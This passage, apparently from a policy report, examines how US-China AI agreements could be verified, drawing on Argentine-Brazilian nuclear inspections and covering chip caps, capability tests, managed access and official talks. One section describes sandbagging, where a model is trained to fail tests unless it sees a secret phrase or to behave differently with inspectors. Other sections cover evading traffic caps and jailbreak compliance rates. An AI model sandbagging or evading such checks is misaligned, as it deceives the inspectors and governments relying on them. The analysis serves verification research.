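A cruder method is to cap the traffic between small groups of chips, which inspectors could do without examining the work itself. Many servers training a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while a small group of chips can answer customers' requests almost alone. The cap would therefore let the site run finished models but keep it from training large ones efficiently.

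Sarbakysh and Moskvin (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026) tested a cap on interconnect traffic using two servers with two chips each. Training produced between 1 and 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, while answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes, so a cap of 1 megabyte a second separated the two. Generating images came close to the cap, at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so inspectors would have to allow for that.

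They also tried to evade the cap with a training method in which the servers exchange corrections only once every 500 steps. This cut the traffic about a hundredfold, but they concluded that the cap still worked. They admit that their set-up was unrealistic in several ways, and methods that need even less communication already exist. The large gap between training and answering requests is encouraging, but a determined government would put more effort and resources into cheating than two researchers with four chips.

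Other pilots are slightly larger. Lucid Computing is fitting equipment to two servers with 16 chips in total at a government-funded research institute. It wants to establish where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will attack the system without showing Lucid their plan, and they have agreed to publish the failures too. Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. Amodo is developing a pilot that will capture network traffic and re-run work on a rack of newer chips. Both Lucid and Amodo stand to gain from demand for such tools.

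The field is small. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on it in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But the head of Amodo estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on the technology full-time, and that governments, companies and donors have spent less than £15 million on it. Amodo has an interest in making the field look neglected, but the size of the pilots suggests the estimate is about right.

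### People as a source of evidence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors might visit a developer's offices to interview staff, read code and check that the company has carried out the tests and protections it promised. It also identifies an easy way to get around these inspections, which is to do the forbidden work in an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

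Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them among the methods that governments could use soonest. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but Argentina hid the plant at Pilcaniyeu even from a senior official of its own atomic energy commission. A frontier training run probably involves more people than Pilcaniyeu did in its early years, though few of them may know what the model is for. Chinese engineers might also face severe punishment for speaking to American inspectors.

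### How much is possible now

Three reports give different impressions of how soon inspections could work. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to. Baker and colleagues think the methods based on chips and sensors can be cheated until engineers make much more progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

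Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much access inspectors would have. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical methods need years of research. But they assume governments would be worried enough about AI to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, where the inspectors could do much of what the missing technology would do. In an emergency, the two sides could switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will want to keep sensitive work secret, which rules out many of these shortcuts. Their assumption is more realistic for Washington and Beijing in late 2026.

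The estimates of two or five years also assume the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind. That effort has hardly begun, with about 15 engineers working full-time worldwide, so a five-year estimate in a 2025 report doesn't mean the tools will be ready by 2030.

### Why a test score is weaker than a weighed cylinder

Two competent inspectors who weigh the same cylinder of uranium will get nearly the same result, and they can check their scale by first weighing a block of known weight. Testers can't check an AI capability test this way, because nobody has a model whose true abilities are known exactly. The score also depends on the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts the tester gives the model.

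A model's failures are hard to interpret because they can be due to chance. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 3% of attempts. If inspectors try 50 times, there is a 22% chance that every attempt fails and they report a score of zero. An attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Inspectors could reduce this problem by running thousands of attempts, which cost little because they are automated.

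More attempts don't help if the tester's method is poor. One team might give the model a short instruction and an hour, and see it succeed 4% of the time. A second team might let it use hacking software, keep notes and learn from its errors over several days, and see it succeed 40% of the time. Both scores would be correct, but only the second would be much use for judging what a skilled criminal could do. A third team might reach 70% next year with the same model, so an inspector can report how well a model did under certain conditions, but not how well it could ever do.

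Developers also have a reason to test their own models half-heartedly. If a high score on a hacking test delays a model's release, the developer benefits from a low one. Cross-inspection would help, since Chinese testers would work hard to find dangers in American models, and American testers would do the same with Chinese models.

The developer could also make the model fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could train the model to do badly on hacking tasks unless the request contained a secret phrase, or arrange for it to behave differently with inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise a test from the wording of the questions or the internet address they came from. A model that had learned to recognise tests might even underperform without its developer's knowledge. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended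 problems of evaluation.

Nuclear inspectors catch dummy fuel by measuring something hard to fake, such as radiation. AI inspectors have a few partial equivalents. They could disguise their tests as ordinary requests. With access to the weights, they could also train the model briefly on a forbidden task and see whether it improved suspiciously fast. But few developers would hand their weights, their most valuable secret, to a foreign inspector.

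Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights to make sure they had the right model. This would work like a seal. As long as the fingerprint stayed the same, earlier test results would still apply to the weights. The fingerprint would not cover the software around the model, so a developer could make the model much more dangerous by giving it better tools without changing the fingerprint.

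Tests are good at showing that a developer has broken a promise not to release a model with a certain ability, but bad at showing that it has kept the promise, because finding the ability proves much more than failing to find it.

### Which promises inspectors could check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. The table lists what inspectors could check with the methods described above.

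| Promise | How to check it | Ready now? | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all large data centres and their chips | Register, chip counts, satellite images | Mostly | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Train no model above a set number of operations | Chip-hour accounts, re-running samples of work | No | Work within the measurement error or at hidden sites |
| Use a site only to run finished models | Cap on traffic between groups of chips | Small prototypes only | Training methods that need little communication |
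| Test every model before release | Fingerprint of the weights, test records, repeat tests | Partly | Models that the developer uses but never releases |
| Release no model that can do a named dangerous task | Capability tests | Partly | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Follow agreed safety procedures | Interviews, whistleblowers, visits to offices | Yes, with access | Violations that few people know about |
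| Keep humans in military decisions that use AI | Almost nothing | No | Nearly everything |

The last row covers the subject Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen, and it is the one inspectors are least able to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent even after five years of work.

The first row, a declaration of chips, comes closest to what ABACC does and would require the least new technology. A declaration does not show whether anyone is using the chips dangerously, but every later check on training depends on it, just as ABACC could not balance a plant's nuclear material account without first knowing the plant existed. Testing before release would be a sensible second promise. Each country can already test the other's open-weight models without asking, to see whether a developer's published results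 are believable.

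## Inspecting without learning the other side's secrets

Most checks useful to American and Chinese inspectors would also bring them close to the other side's trade secrets. Brazil and the IAEA ran into the same conflict in 2004 at Resende, where Brazil was preparing to start a commercial uranium enrichment plant. They settled it within the year, but the settlement relied on uranium having to enter and leave a plant through pipes, whereas AI models can leave in other ways.

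### What Brazil hid at Resende

A state company was equipping the plant with centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. The bearings that hold a centrifuge's spinning cylinder wear out, and TerraDaily reported Brazil's claim that only its design used magnets to hold up both ends, so that neither was attached to an axle. Brazil considered this a commercial advantage and feared that inspectors would pass the idea to competitors. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, says that Brazil also reportedly worried that two hours would not be long enough to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in.

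When IAEA inspectors visited a Brazilian enrichment plant in April 2004, officials let them monitor uranium entering and leaving but barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. The IAEA wanted to see the machines, as it did at enrichment plants elsewhere. Brazil had a precedent, since the IAEA had let the Brazilian navy shield a group of centrifuges at a pilot plant for several years.

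*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, questioned Brazil's explanation because the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets. It suggested that Brazil was instead hiding where the design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested a German engineer whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the article cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too.

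Whether or not that was true, a screen that protects a legitimate secret can also protect an embarrassing one. A Chinese developer that had filled a data centre with smuggled American chips would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and would probably cite commercial confidentiality.

### Watching the pipes

Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge, by measuring the uranium that enters and leaves. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 70 kilograms of uranium-235. It ships 1,250 kilograms enriched to 3.5%, the level Brazil had promised not to exceed, and keeps 8,750 kilograms of leftover uranium at 0.3%. The product contains 43.75 kilograms of uranium-235 and the leftovers contain 26.25, which adds up to the 70 that came in. If the operator had secretly removed 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one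 significant quantity of high enriched uranium, more than a third of the uranium-235 would be missing.

Inspectors need only scales, radiation detectors and a few samples for this calculation, but it covers only the uranium they know about. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* warned that the screen could hide a pipe carrying uranium from a second, undeclared supply. By its figures, about three tonnes of uranium would be enough for one bomb, and enriching it would take less than a fifth of the annual capacity of the plant's first stage. The declared uranium would still balance. The plant would seem a little inefficient, but inspectors who had never seen the machines wouldn't know how efficient it should be.

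In September 2004, Brazil presented a proposal to the IAEA and ABACC in Vienna to settle the dispute. On 19 October it let inspectors see the previously hidden pipes and valves, while panels still covered other components. The next month ABACC and the IAEA tested a method that used photographs to check the layout of the first group of centrifuges without inspectors seeing the machines, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004). On 25 November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow "credible inspections" and still protect what was commercially sensitive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

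The plan called for seals and surveillance equipment at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module but would have to redesign the casings for later modules. Designing a building or machine to hide a secret part is usually easier than putting up screens when inspectors arrive.

The settlement did not solve the problem of spare capacity. Inspectors who can see every pipe can be fairly confident that nobody is feeding in extra uranium on the day of the visit, but they still rely on the operator to tell them how much the centrifuges could enrich if someone connected a new supply. Unannounced inspections reduce this risk. ABACC carried out four in Brazil in 2004 and 15 in 2024.

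In September 2003, seven months before the dispute with the IAEA became public, ABACC reached its own agreement with Brazil on how to inspect Resende. Its Commission then asked a group of specialists in sensitive nuclear plants to review the plan. They recommended extra measures, which the Commission approved in April 2004 and Brazil accepted. ABACC's plan became the basis for the talks with the IAEA.

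Half of the Commission's members were Argentine. Argentina had more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than the IAEA's officials did, so its agreement is good evidence that the panels were tolerable. But Argentina may also have agreed because it expected to want similar protection for its own enrichment technology. The IAEA's reluctance to accept the plant without seeing the machines probably helped inspectors gain access to the piping, which is another benefit of having a third party.

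### Managed access

The Additional Protocol, which neither Argentina nor Brazil has adopted, calls such arrangements managed access. A country may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of some areas to protect commercial secrets, but if this blocks a check, it has to help them find another way to get the assurance they need, as Brazil did with the photographs.

Managed access suits AI reasonably well. A developer could cover screens, remove customers' names from its records and keep inspectors out of the research offices, as long as the inspectors could still count the chips and check what work the chips had done. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and military bases so that inspectors wouldn't see unrelated secrets, an approach similar to Brazil's redesigned casings.

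The United States accepted the Additional Protocol with a national security exclusion that lets it decide what inspectors may not see. Brazilian officials have suggested they would want the same, according to Squassoni and Fite. Such an exclusion would be much more damaging in an AI agreement, because armed forces can use the same models as civilian customers. A government could exempt a whole data centre by running one military program in it.

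### Three ways for AI secrets to leak

Inspectors at Resende measured what went in and came out, and looked at the equipment only as far as necessary to be sure there was no other way in or out. The same approach is possible for AI in principle. Testers can type questions into a model and judge the answers without having its weights, much as inspectors can measure enriched uranium without seeing a centrifuge. Inspectors could also use a data centre's electricity and network traffic to estimate how much compute it uses, without reading any customer's data.

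A model's weights are much easier to steal than a centrifuge design. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second network link could copy in 80 seconds. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished product, whereas an inspector who memorised the shape of Brazil's bearings would still have needed engineers, a factory and probably years of work to build a centrifuge. Inspectors should therefore handle weights only on a computer that cannot send anything out.

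Testing a model can also reveal the inspectors' secrets. If an American team asked a Chinese model 200 questions about one family of viruses, the Chinese developer would learn what American biologists were worried about, and some of the questions might contain useful knowledge. The developer could also keep the questions and train its next model to answer them harmlessly. The team could mix its real questions with thousands of others, but a careful developer might still pick out the real ones. The most sensitive tests draw on classified knowledge and will probably never leave the country that wrote them.

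A model's answers can also leak its abilities, because a developer can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers until it performs similarly, which is called distillation. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that anyone who can question a model to test it can collect the answers needed to do this. Limiting the number of questions would help, but it would also weaken the test, because inspectors need thousands of attempts to find a dangerous ability that appears only occasionally. At 20,000 words an attempt, 3,000 attempts at a long hacking task would give the testers 60 million words of output from a rival's model.

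### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

The United States and China start from different positions. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI or any American university can download and test them for as long as it likes. The tests run on American computers, so the Chinese developer never sees the questions. American testers can also retrain a model to see what it can do without its safeguards.

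The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers need the developer's permission, or at least an account, to examine one. Dong complains that Anthropic first gave only selected institutions access to its Mythos model when it introduced the model in April 2026, and that access to such systems follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. American companies would reply that Mythos's hacking ability made it dangerous, which is a good reason not to give it to a rival's government.

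The difference in openness makes a simple exchange hard to negotiate. Washington has little reason to let Chinese inspectors test closed American models in return for access to Chinese models it can already download. Beijing could reasonably argue that its companies have already been far more open than America's and that it is owed something in return.

But Americans who download a model can't see whether its developer uses a more capable version internally, or how much compute it took to train the public one. Chinese companies are also keeping some of their best models closed. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. If other Chinese developers do the same, American testers will lose much of what they can now learn without an agreement, and Washington will have more to gain from one.

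Negotiators could also give up on an equal exchange, as Washington and Moscow did in the INF Treaty. An AI agreement could cover every model above a certain level of ability, whoever made it and whether or not its weights were public. American companies would have more to reveal at first and would probably object loudly.

### Rooms, devices and proofs

Several designs could let inspectors test a closed model without learning its secrets. In the simplest, the host runs the test while inspectors watch. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to know how often an American model can break into a practice network. The developer loads the model onto a computer with no outside connection, in a room that both sides have searched. The inspectors compare the digital fingerprint of the model's weights with one the developer registered earlier. They then load their test, using software that engineers from both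 countries have read line by line.

The computer makes 3,000 attempts and marks each one as a success or a failure. Only the marks leave the room, and at 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, they are useless for distillation. Afterwards both sides watch a technician destroy the drives, which protects both the weights and the inspectors' questions.

Such a test would be weaker than an ordinary one. Good testers read what the model did, and if it misunderstood an instruction, they try again. Inspectors who see only a score of zero can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, the test was faulty or the model deliberately underperformed. They could ask to read a random 1% of the attempts inside the room, without taking notes out. Thirty long transcripts would show most of the obvious faults and give little help to anyone trying to imitate the model.

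The host would also worry that a foreign device might record secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host's device might give false readings. American and Russian weapons scientists faced this problem in the 1990s when they worked on detectors to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. A full radiation reading might have revealed a warhead's design, so the detector was to show only a red or green light, which both sides then had to trust.

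One remedy is to choose the equipment at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and four to take home and dismantle. If the host had doctored five, the inspectors would have only about a 2% chance of using a doctored device and finding nothing wrong with the other four. If it had doctored only one, they would have a 10% chance of using it and a 40% chance of catching it. This works only if dismantling a device reveals the tampering, which is far from certain for a chip with billions of parts.

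Cryptography may eventually remove some of the need for trusted devices. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. But Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the proof systems they cite hid the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

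Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system might do the reviewing. It could read a developer's code and records on a sealed computer, report only whether the developer had kept a promise, and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had seen. However, the two governments would have to agree on which model to use, and each would suspect that the other had trained it to be lenient. Scher and Thiergart say the idea depends on AI becoming more capable and more reliable, and they expect low-tech methods to matter most if governments need inspections soon. For now, inspections would rely on watched rooms, locked doors and people checking each other's bags.

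### What happened when rival companies tried it

The American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. They looked for bad tendencies, such as a willingness to take harmful actions, and did not try to simulate full attacks. Both companies published their findings.

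Neither company gave the other its model weights. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that the testers used the ordinary APIs that the companies sell to software developers, with some safety filters relaxed. All the models were publicly available, so each company learned little about the other's technology that a paying customer couldn't have found out. This made the trial easy to agree to but limited what it could reveal about models still in development.

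In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, on a Chinese financial news site, summarised the terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan, relaying a podcast's account, writes that the companies drew up contracts and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

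Ehsan offers some plausible reasons, including distillation, the loss of trade secrets and legal liability. If a rival warned a company in writing that its model was dangerous and the company released it anyway, anyone the model harmed could use the warning in court. A company that refuses to be tested has no such warning. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing will probably not last unless a rule requires everyone to take part. Argentina and Brazil likewise got regular inspections only through a binding agreement.

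Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed a wider scheme in September 2026. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers would let competitors test their models before release, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Musk argued that they could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator. Testing before release would be far more useful than the 2025 trial, but it would also give each company an early look at its rivals' products.

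OpenAI and Anthropic could have sued each other for breaking a promise to delete data. An American company and a Chinese government laboratory could hardly expect each other's courts to enforce the same promise. If two companies under the same legal system left unreleased models out of their draft, the United States and China are unlikely to begin with them. They could more realistically start with released but closed models, which the host could run under observation.

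The companies have also had trouble with independent evaluators, who are not competitors. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the protections under discussion include having company staff watch the reviewers at work and requiring reviewers to promise not to work at two AI companies at once.

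Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it usually removed secret details and let reviewers say when it had made large cuts. A joint inspectorate could borrow OpenAI's rule by leaving secrets out of its published reports but always stating how much it had left out, so that other governments would know when a report that found no violations had omitted a lot.

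A ban on working for two companies would be much harder to reconcile with ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from industry, because an American who inspected a Chinese developer might return to a job at OpenAI days later.

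## The American and Chinese evaluators, and what their governments have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has an agency that can both test frontier models expertly and make companies submit to testing. An AI version of ABACC would have to recruit from a small American testing centre without legal powers and a group of powerful Chinese ministries with little publicly known experience of testing for the most serious dangers. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel, but had published nothing that provided for joint testing or inspection.

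### CAISI and its competitors in Washington

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards laboratory NIST. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it more national security work, including looking for weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Asia Society calls CAISI the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models.

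All these agreements are voluntary. CAISI can't license a model, delay its release or demand access to one that a company hasn't shared, whereas ABACC's inspectors have a treaty right to enter a nuclear plant.

American and Chinese evaluators can test each other's open-weight models without an agreement, and CAISI has published several tests of Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported on three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate. Joint inspectors could adopt the test of malicious requests, but Beijing would not let a foreign agency grade its companies on politics.

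American politics has also made CAISI less stable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June, according to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order. A Chinese partner would reasonably wonder whether CAISI could publish a finding that embarrassed the White House.

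The June order created a voluntary review led by the national security agencies, with help from CAISI. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The agencies test its hacking ability on a classified benchmark, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model".

The threshold is secret for a good reason, since publishing it could reveal what American hackers can do. But this means China can't know what the threshold is, whereas Argentina and Brazil both know what ABACC counts as a significant quantity of uranium and could hardly have agreed on what to look for otherwise. American testers also couldn't run the benchmark on a Chinese company's computers without risking exposing it.

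The National Security Agency, which protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, also expects a major role in deciding how and when companies release models. The Office of the National Cyber Director played a large part in drafting the order and has tried to take the lead on frontier models, although it usually works on network defense. Treasury Secretary Bessent manages the talks with China because they grew out of the trade negotiations he leads, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little background in AI.

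The Department of Energy has the longest record of classified testing. Since April 2024, its nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks nuclear, radiological and biological risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange with China, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to get help building such weapons. Hacking is harder to discuss while Washington accuses China of cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

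That argument is sound for choosing a topic. But nuclear weapons knowledge is also among the most closely guarded in either country, so the testers could compare general methods much more easily than questions or results. The Energy Department's laboratories ran an exchange with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, and it ended amid American allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. Chinese inspectors would be foreign nationals, so an inspection agreement would need an exemption from rules like this one before they could query a model.

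### Evaluators and regulators in China

CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart at international meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It launched around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA has no power over Chinese companies and has mainly represented Chinese experts abroad.

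The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does much of the technical work. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The laboratory's researchers then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons and copying themselves, and concluded that none had crossed the framework's "red lines". Their work is similar to CAISI's, although they can test closed American models only as customers.

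The laboratory also develops a family of models called Intern. American companies would object to being inspected by a competitor, but there is a precedent for one organisation both developing a technology and checking it. Argentina's atomic energy commission both ran much of the country's nuclear programme and regulated it until 1994, two years after ABACC's inspections began.

Unlike CAISI, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can require companies to undergo assessments. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register. Under technical rules issued in 2024, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

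The regulator has more practice than any American agency at making companies test their models, but most of the risks on its list concern what a model says, such as political content, discrimination or insults. A model could pass the tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Asia Society lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, including the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, and the armed forces, but concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Washington has a similar problem, because the people there who understand the models best have no authority over them.

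### Could either side accept the other's inspectors?

CAISI has a problem as an inspector in China because it belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. An American counting chips in a Shanghai data centre would work for the department that decides whether those chips are allowed there, and the host would expect any smuggled ones to appear in an enforcement case.

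According to AsiaOne, the department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, giving Beijing another reason for concern. The restrictions included chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while China tried to develop its own.

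The governments could agree that inspectors would report a site's total computing power but not who made the chips. That would be enough to account for chip-hours without turning the inspection into customs enforcement. But American officials would find it hard to explain to Congress why their inspectors had seen smuggled chips and said nothing.

Chips rented abroad are a separate difficulty. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, for example, inspectors with access only to American and Chinese territory could not visit the site. Argentina and Brazil did not have this problem because each kept its nuclear plants in its own country.

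American companies would have their own objections to Chinese inspectors. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so even a professor from Tsinghua might have to pass on what they saw. The US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its export blacklist in March 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. Chinese companies would be just as suspicious of an American inspector with a security clearance.

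Cross-inspection relies on each side being eager to catch the other, so hostility alone wouldn't disqualify an inspector. The difficulty is that the inspectors' employers might also use the information for other purposes.

### State commissions then, private companies now

The governments of Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear energy commission, and officials of the two commissions had known each other for years before the inspections began. The governments also owned the enrichment plants that their presidents decided to open to each other.

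Trump can't open OpenAI or Anthropic to Chinese engineers in the same way without the companies' consent or a law from Congress. The leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also private, but Beijing has much stronger means of making them cooperate.

Private companies can be inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China. The 1998 American law that put the treaty into effect lets the government seek a warrant if a company refuses to let the inspectors in. It also forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad, and an AI company would want much the same rule for its model's answers. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. But the chemical inspectors work for an agency to which nearly every country belongs, and legislators may be much less willing to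 allow warrants for inspections by the Chinese government.

ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from industry would also be hard to copy in Washington. The White House removed the head of CAISI after four days for having worked at an AI company, which suggests that Americans would disagree about who should serve as their own inspectors before they considered China's.

### The official talks, 2024–2026

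In Geneva on 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI for the first time. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the technical ministries. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American chip controls.

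Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while the United States treated them as a specialist channel for managing risk. The talks produced no joint statement or project.

Asia Society says the Geneva channel ended mainly because its staff were general diplomats without technical capacity or authority over models. Better staff might have helped, but a new president who cared more about chip controls is probably enough to explain why it ended.

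The record since then is easy to overstate, because the governments have mostly published separate accounts.

| Date and place | What the two sides agreed | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing specific | Each government, separately |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start government talks on AI | China's foreign ministry, with informal remarks by Trump and Bessent |
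| September 2026, Washington | To hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | Each government, separately |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television |

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some AI guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Each government could follow such a protocol at home without checking the other.

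The idea then moved into the trade talks. In July the two sides were planning a meeting on AI before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their economic negotiators discussed AI that September. Using the trade talks gave the subject a powerful sponsor in Bessent, but also tied it to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Sheehan had warned against mixing AI safety with bargaining over exports.

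China listed eight outcomes from Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the seventh sets up the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is in November. The seventh outcome contains nothing about testing or inspection.

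The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, but it promises the next exchange "by" November and calls the subject "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Argentine and Brazilian engineers spent years making their accounting systems match before inspections began, while the United States and China have yet to agree on a name for the technology they might inspect.

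They also disagree about where the talks should lead. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation. Beijing could therefore accept a two-country inspectorate as a step towards a universal agency, while Washington would want an assurance that it would not lead to one.

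The closest anyone has come to joint testing was before the Shenzhen meeting, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. China's public summary of the dialogue doesn't list that subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but the account describes no specific mechanism for doing so. Bessent was more definite in an interview afterwards, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

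Taken literally, the first promise would cover a ship's automatic missile defences, while the second would cover neither those nor most everyday military uses of AI. Without a published text, an inspector wouldn't know which promise to check.

### The incident channel

The emergency channel, the most practical result so far, is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. The public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

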